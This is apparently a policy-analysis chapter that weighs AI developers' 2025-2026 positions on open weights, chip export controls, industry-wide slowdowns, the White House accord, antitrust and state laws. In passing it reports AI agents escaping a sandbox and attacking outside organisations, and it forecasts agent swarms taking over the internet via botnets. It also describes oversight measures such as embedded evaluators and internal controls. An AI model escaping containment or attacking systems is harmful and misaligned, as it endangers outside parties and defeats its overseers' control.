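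Many of the signatories have a commercial reason to believe this. Open models help Nvidia sell chips partly because, as Tom's Hardware explains, they often run in company clusters and regional clouds, whose owners, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own chips. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, would like to pay less for them. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". On the other side, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that plentiful open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic.

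OpenAI's signature on the letter is harder to explain, because the company sells mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Shortly before, it had to work closely with officials to release a model of its own. Signing also required little of OpenAI, since the letter did not commit it to publishing anything.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best public evidence in this dispute, and it mostly favours the signatories. The attacking models were closed models inside OpenAI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used an open model that it could run itself. The News reports that this model was Chinese. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, concludes that the incident counts against a "walled garden approach".

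But one incident cannot show that open models are safer overall. Closed developers could reduce such refusals by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. The incident also has no bearing on biology, where Amodei makes his strongest point. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but even a fast vaccine programme takes far longer, so a model that helps someone weaponise a virus may help attackers much more than defenders. Amodei cites no test showing that current open models can give such help, and he wants tests before release to settle the question.

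Amodei would apply the same tests to open and closed models, but two equally capable models could get opposite results. Anthropic's framework calls for evaluating a model as deployed, including its safeguards. A closed model could pass because its developer filters requests and watches for misuse, while an evaluator of an open model would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. If the danger is real, the different results are correct, and they would also be worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

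The premise about alternatives is the weakest of the three. A US rule that keeps American weights private achieves little if a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model a month later. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also vulnerable to them. Without that cooperation, the case for restricting open weights in one country depends on how far ahead its developers are.

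### Holding back foreign rivals

OpenAI made an early version of the argument about China in March 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model called R1. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in the company's response to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Lehane argued that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data, and that the Chinese government could make it alter its models to cause harm.

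OpenAI suggested a narrower ban than some headlines implied. Lehane listed possible security conditions for data centres in Tier I countries, the US allies with the freest access to American chips. One condition was a ban on Chinese equipment, and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that it was unclear whether this meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. The privacy argument is much stronger for the online service, because a bank that runs the weights on its own servers need not send DeepSeek anything. A downloaded model could still be affected by hidden manipulation, but Lehane said that China could order this and gave no example of it.

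OpenAI also cited DeepSeek to ask for fewer limits on itself. In its submission, the company sought relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material, arguing that both would keep American companies from falling behind China. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of it. The concern about DeepSeek may still be valid, but the earlier lobbying is a reason to check each request separately.

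In 2026, the main dispute was over chips. Export controls limit training indirectly, because a developer that cannot get enough advanced chips cannot train the largest models. Amodei supports the controls because he expects powerful AI to become the main source of military strength, so that even a three-year lead could be overwhelming. He argues that models become more capable with more computing power and that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so selling it American ones would help it through the years it needs to build its own industry. His argument applies whether or not China publishes its models, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for its army.

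Jensen Huang draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said that the US is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, as long as the US gets the most advanced chips first. According to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he believes a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology.

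Both men argue for policies that would help their companies. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and might find chips easier to buy if those developers could not buy them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned against putting profit before national security, and that Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having done so. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who does not represent an AI developer, also supports controls, particularly on chipmaking equipment.

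China's behaviour is better evidence than either executive's predictions. In early 2026, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Nvidia reported in August that the Chinese government had restricted those sales. This weakens Huang's argument, because a government that limits its purchases is unlikely to become dependent on them. The restrictions are consistent with Amodei's January prediction that China would develop its own chips "one way or another", but they also weaken his claim that legal sales give China a big boost, because China gets no help from chips it doesn't buy.

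The smuggling reports suggest that Chinese developers still want American chips badly. Scott described reports of chips being diverted to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Few would go to this trouble if domestic chips were as good. The reports also show that the existing controls don't fully keep Chinese developers from using American chips.

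Kimi K3 is the hardest case for Amodei to explain, because Moonshot came close to the frontier despite the export controls. He attributes such progress partly to distillation, which needs much less computing than training from scratch. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese developers of illicitly distilling its models, though the technique itself is common in the industry. Amodei argues that distillation can bring China within a few months of the US but not ahead of it. His central premise would be wrong if a Chinese developer took a lasting lead without large numbers of American chips. Huang's would be wrong if Chinese buyers kept moving to domestic chips even when both governments allowed them to buy American ones.

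Mishcon de Reya raises two objections to Anthropic's position. First, AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books, so they are badly placed to complain about others copying their models' answers. Second, Anthropic sells to the US government, so its worry is about the wrong state having powerful AI, which "is not a safety argument". The second objection is fair, within limits, because Amodei's claim is about authoritarian power, and a reader can accept it without learning whether Anthropic's own models are safe.

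### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic warns about the risks of frontier models and also trains them. The usual defence is that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier because a less careful one would otherwise lead. Amodei's argument that democracies must build powerful AI before autocracies do applies similar reasoning to countries.

The version about companies has four premises:

1. Someone will build these models soon, whatever the careful developer does.
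2. The developer is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
3. Leading allows it to reduce the danger, for example by studying the newest models or influencing the law.
4. This benefit outweighs the harm of adding another competitor to the race.

The argument depends on the second premise, because even if someone will build the models, that is no reason for this particular company to do it.

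In a hypothetical example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careless developer leads the race and 6% if a careful one does. A careful developer that competes has a one in four chance of leading, so its entry cuts the overall risk from 10% to 9%. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the faster race adds two percentage points whoever wins, the risk rises to 11%, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. If that developer is no more careful than the others, its entry only adds the risk from a faster race.

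Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use this argument. Anthropic can use it about OpenAI, and OpenAI about DeepSeek. In his submission, Lehane asked the government to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", and Huang makes a related point about chips, saying that the US cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". A Chinese developer that distrusts American companies could say the same about them. If all these developers are persuaded, they all keep training, and each gives the others a reason to continue. A company would also have a profit motive to train the models anyway, so making the argument reveals little about its motives.

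There is some evidence that a careful developer can do good by building frontier models. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. A non-profit could also have campaigned for those laws, but legislators would find it harder to dismiss a frontier developer's support as ignorance of the business. Project Glasswing is a better example, because only a company with an advanced cyber model could have offered defenders early access to it.

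Amodei's own account of distillation is evidence against the argument that careful developers should stay at the frontier. If Chinese developers can come within months of the frontier by training on American models' answers, then a careful company that advances the frontier also helps its less careful rivals advance. Anthropic could reply that these rivals would otherwise copy another company's model. But that reply holds only while another company has an equally good model, and the argument for staying at the frontier depends on the careful developer sometimes being ahead.

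A developer that makes this argument would have a weaker case if outside examiners found its safeguards no better than its rivals', or if rivals brought their own launches forward whenever it released a model. Its case would also be weaker if rivals slowed down when it slowed down, which would suggest that it had been driving the race. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 may eventually provide evidence on this, but it will be hard to interpret because each company had its own reasons to stop.

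Amodei writes that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants developers to accept more outside accountability than private firms usually do, rather than asking the public to trust that Anthropic is careful. One example he offers is the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. The argument for staying at the frontier fits well with such checks. It gives a developer no reason to resist a limit that binds everyone, because then no careless rival could take the lead. The developer can still object that the rule wouldn't reach some rivals, most obviously those in China.

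## Developers' calls in 2026 to slow the whole industry

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest US AI developers said the whole industry should slow down. At the same time, their companies were raising money, launching products and answering for safety failures, so outsiders can compare what the executives asked for with what they did.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories included Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI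 safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories wanted a slowdown to be possible later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company could therefore endorse the letter without changing its plans.

They also did not specify what pacing would involve. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, spent most of a week drafting possible US rules, and its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computers only to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published code and results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement discourages companies from disguising other research as safety work, because they would be giving the results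 to their competitors. The third rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance, perhaps at about 1% a month.

These rules would affect profits differently. Under the 70% rule, a company short of chips might earn more for a while, because it would switch computers from training new models to serving paying customers. The risk cap could stop one company but not its rivals. The group warns that a hostile government could abuse this cap, whereas a rule on computing would apply to every frontier company equally.

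### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is more specific than most in the debate, and readers can check it by September 2027.

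Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though he noted that some of these agreements would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

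Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). He added that coordination would allow this delay "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But he warned that if US companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

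This ceiling is a problem for the plan, because Amodei himself believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US. A lead that short would not allow an extra year or two. The US would first have to widen its lead, for example through the export controls he supports, or persuade China to slow down as well. The AI Futures Project partly answers this by arguing that if US companies slowed down, Chinese ones would also have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal.

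*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the other leading developers responded to the essay within nine hours. Their posts did not commit any company to anything. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

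The government left any slowdown to the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next morning that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, and he opposed a moratorium (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). President Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces". Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration, said it was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown.

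### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four steps:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
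2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

None of the four steps in the accord limits the speed of development, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open whether the steps will become law "over time".

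Huang's signature also suggests that the accord asked for little, since he had said only weeks earlier that companies should develop AI as fast as they can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Two proposals on 30 November

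By the end of November, the politics had changed. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles he proposed for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
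2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models. The government can block releases, internal use and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
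5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fourth principle, Amodei suggested a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen say it would last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period for itself on a trial basis, but of only 14 days. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is at least three times as long as Amodei's proposal. If that rule had been in force on 30 November, companies could have used only models that finished training by the end of February.

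Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not a response to any incident. Lotz reports that Amodei was ready to extend the delay if necessary.

Altman and Brockman published a memo on the same day, saying they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than lose human control of the future by building it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

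OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The score is easy to compute but would be a poor safety limit on its own, because later training can make a model much better at hacking or acting independently without lowering its perplexity. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say what that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

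### Why rivals may need legal cover

In OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. US antitrust law rests on a similar belief, which makes it risky for competitors to slow down together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined this problem in June, just after Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

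Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. If three developers agreed not to release new models before March, a court might treat them as a cartel.

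Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a group of engineers argued that competing on price would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But companies would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. Federal officials could not fully reassure them, because state attorneys general can sue independently.

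Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that shows how much the legal risk depends on the design. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops working on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety conditions. The table compares three versions of this scheme with a legal requirement to stop.

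| How developers come to stop | Antitrust risk | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because a court may see the contracts as one joint restraint | The auditor needs access and authority at every company |
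| They promise one another to stop, with checks and consequences for cheating | High, because a court may condemn the agreement outright | Someone must decide when the pause starts and ends |
| A law orders them to stop | Very little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

The promises and checks that would hold companies to a pact to slow down would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that the pact existed. An exemption from antitrust law would remove this problem. On 14 September, Saunders wrote that Congress had already drafted the bill the companies wanted. Days later, Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to attach such an exemption to a defence bill. The exemption had not become law by 2 December, when VandeHei and Allen wrote that no new laws had passed since Amodei's first essay.

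Lawyers and critics disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, offered contributors the position that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". That suspicion is reasonable, since a loosely worded exemption could let a few large companies coordinate their product launches, and perhaps their prices. But the legal risk is real. Felstead, who has no model to sell, also considers it serious, though he opposes any general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions against ordinary collusion.

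The wording of a bill would therefore be better evidence of a company's motives than its request for one. A company worried mainly about safety could accept an exemption that covered only pauses triggered by a failed test, excluded agreements about prices and customers, and expired after a few years. Amodei's five principles do not include an antitrust exemption, and a law that slowed every frontier company would make one largely unnecessary.

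### Three explanations and what they predict

The developers may have called for a slowdown because they were alarmed, wanted to protect a lead, or hoped to avoid harsher rules. These motives can coexist, but an outsider would expect something different from each.

| | Sincere alarm | Protection of a lead | Avoidance of harsher rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Calls follow new evidence of danger, regardless of elections or share sales | Calls come when rivals are catching up, or before investors value the company | Calls come when lawmakers threaten to act, and fade when the threat does |
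| Content | Enforceable limits that also cost the caller a lot | Limits that cost rivals more, or that the caller already meets | Vague or voluntary measures; federal rules that override stricter state laws |
| Unilateral action | Some costly steps, but probably no long pause alone, because a less careful rival could take the lead | None that would shrink the lead | Visible but cheap steps |

Anthropic offered in June to pause if others did, before the attack by OpenAI's agents and before the September rush in Congress. That timing makes the offer hard to explain as an attempt to head off a crackdown. Alarm is a better explanation, although Anthropic also filed a draft for its stock market listing in June and had reason to care about its image.

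The September statements are consistent with both real alarm and an attempt to avoid regulation. They followed the summer's security incidents, but they also came 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were pressing Johnson to keep the House in session and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk's reply is the clearest sign that something besides evidence mattered, because he changed his public position within an hour of the essay. He probably learned little about AI in that hour, but calling for a slowdown is easier once a rival has done so.

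The November proposals are no easier to interpret. Calls for a slowdown grew stronger after the accord, even though Trump had made clear that he wanted the industry to police itself. This could suggest that developers had motives besides avoiding regulation, but by then the Democrats had won Congress and the threat of regulation had returned.

The accord would suit a company trying to avoid harsher rules, because it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Amodei's November plan would not suit such a company. He wants to let the government block training runs, opposes broad preemption of state laws, and says that complying with a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

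The November plan is also hard to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. Anthropic would have to wait 60 to 90 days instead of the current 14, and the longer wait would probably hurt the leaders most. Two parts of the plan fit that explanation better. Anthropic had already accepted embedded evaluators when it asked for a law requiring them, and Amodei's measures against China, which include a crackdown on distillation, would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

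A desire to protect a lead explains the other companies' support even less well. If Anthropic was ahead in September, as Karpf believes, an industry-wide slowdown would have made it harder for OpenAI to catch up, though OpenAI might still have gained if the rules kept newcomers out.

A company also risks less than it appears to by proposing strict rules if it does not expect them to become law. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. A company's lobbying on an actual bill would therefore be better evidence of what it wants.

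OpenAI's memo is somewhere in between. It calls for proof of safeguards before each new threshold, which could stop a training run, but it specifies no threshold or enforcer, so it does not yet restrict anyone.

Anthropic's unilateral delay is the best evidence that the alarm is sincere, because six weeks could be a large part of its lead. A company that did not believe in the danger would not risk that much, so the delay is more persuasive than an essay. But Anthropic measured the delay against its own private schedule, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was ready to start in November. Embedded evaluators could check this.

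OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training or testing. Even a company with no wider concerns would probably have stopped to fix the problem, so the pause is weaker evidence of such concerns than a delay without an incident would be.

The two companies' listings are weak evidence about their motives. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. According to Basu, its leaked prospectus included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks before they sell shares, so the warning is not clear evidence of candor. Nor does the listing show that the alarm was false, since the money can pay for safety work as well as training.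 But it does bring in new shareholders, who may object to another delay.

Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's listing, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private. Alarm could explain the delay, but so could ordinary commercial concerns, since OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outsiders. Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the postponement did not leave it short of money. On the day of the accord, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more independent, while the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the attacks.

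Alarm therefore explains more of Anthropic's actions than of OpenAI's, and avoidance best explains the accord. Commercial interest may still have influenced how Anthropic acted on its alarm. A company can slow down in several ways, and Amodei recommended one that he said would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

### The critics and the replies

On the night the September essay appeared, Sacks responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. In a post quoted by Berkowitz, he wrote that a refusal would expose their appeal as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". Saunders also quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

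Sacks is right about the law, at least for a company acting alone, because antitrust rules restrict agreements and Anthropic needs nobody's consent to stop training. Stanton quotes Amodei's reply that a single defecting company can endanger the public, however careful the others are. Anthropic had made a related argument in June, that a lone pause would change which company leads without giving society time to deliberate.

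Sacks's dare is a poor test of motive. A greedy company would refuse to stop alone in order to keep its sales, but a frightened one may also refuse, because a less careful rival would take over. Smaller steps are more informative, and both companies took some. Sacks nevertheless repeated the charge of regulatory capture after the November essay, this time arguing that only large developers could afford the fixed costs. He could fairly say that one company's six-week delay does not slow the industry, but his dare cannot distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones if no step short of a full stop would count in a company's favour.

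Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He thinks the proposals all benefit the company and that it will revise them if they get in its way. He also objects to letting the industry design its own oversight, doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent of it, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law more aggressively.

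In September, Amodei called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself was already too strong. He answered it more fully in his November essay, where he proposed licensed testers and a power to block training. He also wrote there that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Karpf's point about the listing is harder to answer. Amodei could say that a careful developer needs the money to stay at the frontier, but that argument works only if its presence there makes AI safer. Outsiders can check the prediction that Anthropic will drop inconvenient commitments. The 14-day wait is voluntary, and its first real test will come when a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic is still waiting.

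Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on preemption and lawsuits, and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei backs. He objects mainly to what Amodei calls the Race to the Top, in which a successful company's good practices spread to its rivals. Amodei says this works partly through hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice influenced their choice, and after a few such conversations those companies usually become more interested in that practice.

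Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". By competing for the lead, the company encourages rivals to copy its practices but also to build more powerful models, and he considers this a bad tradeoff if the practices are not good enough. He also argues that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and acknowledges in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. But he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes has not.

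A deeper disagreement is whether careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, a few months of extra care at each stage may be enough; otherwise, pacing only postpones the danger, and the case for a pause or a ban becomes much stronger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can hold the company to that promise only if it says in advance what evidence would change its mind.

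## Arguments developers use against outside limits

Developers usually say they support regulation in principle but object to a particular bill, arguing that it would slow innovation, let China take the lead, conflict with other states' laws or require what companies already do. Each objection is stronger against some rules than others.

### Slower innovation

Developers pressed this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill went well beyond the transparency laws that followed it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the think tank CSIS, SB 1047 placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and included a "kill switch" for shutting a model down completely. *California ai regulation news stories* recounts that OpenAI warned the bill could hamper the industry's growth. After amendments softened the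 bill, Anthropic concluded that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, amid a backlash from technology companies. But one reason he gave in his veto message points towards wider regulation. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

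Nobody can measure the burden SB 1047 would have imposed, since it never took effect. Its milder successor, SB 53, has not stopped progress at the frontier. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Anthropic released Mythos to a restricted group the following April. That doesn't prove the law imposed no burden, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Economic theory does not support the general claim that safety rules hold back useful products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can backfire. A stronger standard that binds both companies can improve safety and performance and leave both companies better off, because it commits each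 to doing its share. The game is idealised, so the result shows only that such gains are possible.

The innovation argument is strongest against a pause, which slows development by design, and against a licence that an understaffed agency takes months to grant. It is weak against disclosure requirements, since audits and reports cost a large developer a tiny share of its revenue and need not delay development.

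This argument is also hard to reconcile with what the same companies said in late 2026. An executive who has asked the whole industry to slow down can still object that a rule would slow work that should continue, such as defences against cyberattacks, but then has to specify which work that includes.

### Losing the lead to China

OpenAI combined the arguments about innovation and competition with China in a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if rules had impeded California's aerospace industry. The Space Race is an odd example of success without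 outside control, because the US government ran the space programme and told its contractors what to build.

A long pause in the United States alone could use up the American lead, which is a sound argument against such a pause, as Amodei accepted in his September essay. The argument is weak against SB 53 because the law does not make anyone wait before training.

OpenAI's conduct further weakens its case. In the same letter, Lehane announced that OpenAI intended to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. If OpenAI can follow those rules and still compete with China, it can probably follow California's. Lehane could answer that several overlapping sets of rules would be too burdensome even if one is manageable, but that objection is about duplication and has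 little to do with China.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the general form of the argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to dominate AI. He argues that a race without safeguards produces shared danger instead of strength. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finishing first removes the risk, because an accident with an American model could harm Americans too. It will not persuade someone who fears a Chinese military lead more than an accident. People on the two sides disagree about how large each risk is, and neither Abiri nor Lehane has measured them.

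### Conflicting state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect developers from state laws that risked "bogging down innovation". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures at the time. That count overstates the problem for frontier developers because state AI bills cover a wide range of subjects. CSIS's comparison of bills that would regulate frontier models covered only six, including the defunct SB 1047.

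Two laws conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other, but the differences CSIS lists are mostly of degree. All nine frameworks in its comparison require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks, and take measures to reduce them. The state laws vary more in which companies and dangers they cover, but a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's usual 15-day deadline.

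Developers have a stronger argument when they complain that state rules duplicate each other than when they complain that the rules conflict. Illinois will require an independent audit once a year, while a Massachusetts proposal would have large developers hire evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If the two states did not accept each other's evaluators or formats, a company might pay four times a year for much the same work.

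In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane argues that states should not conduct highly technical reviews that need classified information. This argument has some merit, because a state office probably cannot judge whether a model gives real help with building a nuclear weapon. But the state can still require a developer to publish its safety plan and hire an auditor.

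By July 2026, when he wrote this, Lehane had moved from attacking the variety of state laws to trying to shape them. Under what he calls "reverse federalism", states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. He cited California, New York and Illinois as already aligned, conceding that the frontier laws passed so far had not produced the feared patchwork. He now warned of "policy creep", in which later states might add further requirements.

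Anthropic wants states to add requirements. Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, describes the company's strategy as a ratchet in which each state exceeds the one before. OpenAI, by contrast, pressed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align the RAISE Act with California's law. Aligning state laws can also weaken them. The original RAISE bill required third-party evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but the signed version does neither. CSIS attributes the removal of the evaluation requirement to fierce opposition, though it doesn't say how much of that came from OpenAI.

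*California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that two executives at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that many state AI bills, including those in California and New York, risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. Because this objection concerns states' powers, it would count against even a well-designed state law, and a court could settle it.

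### Federal preemption

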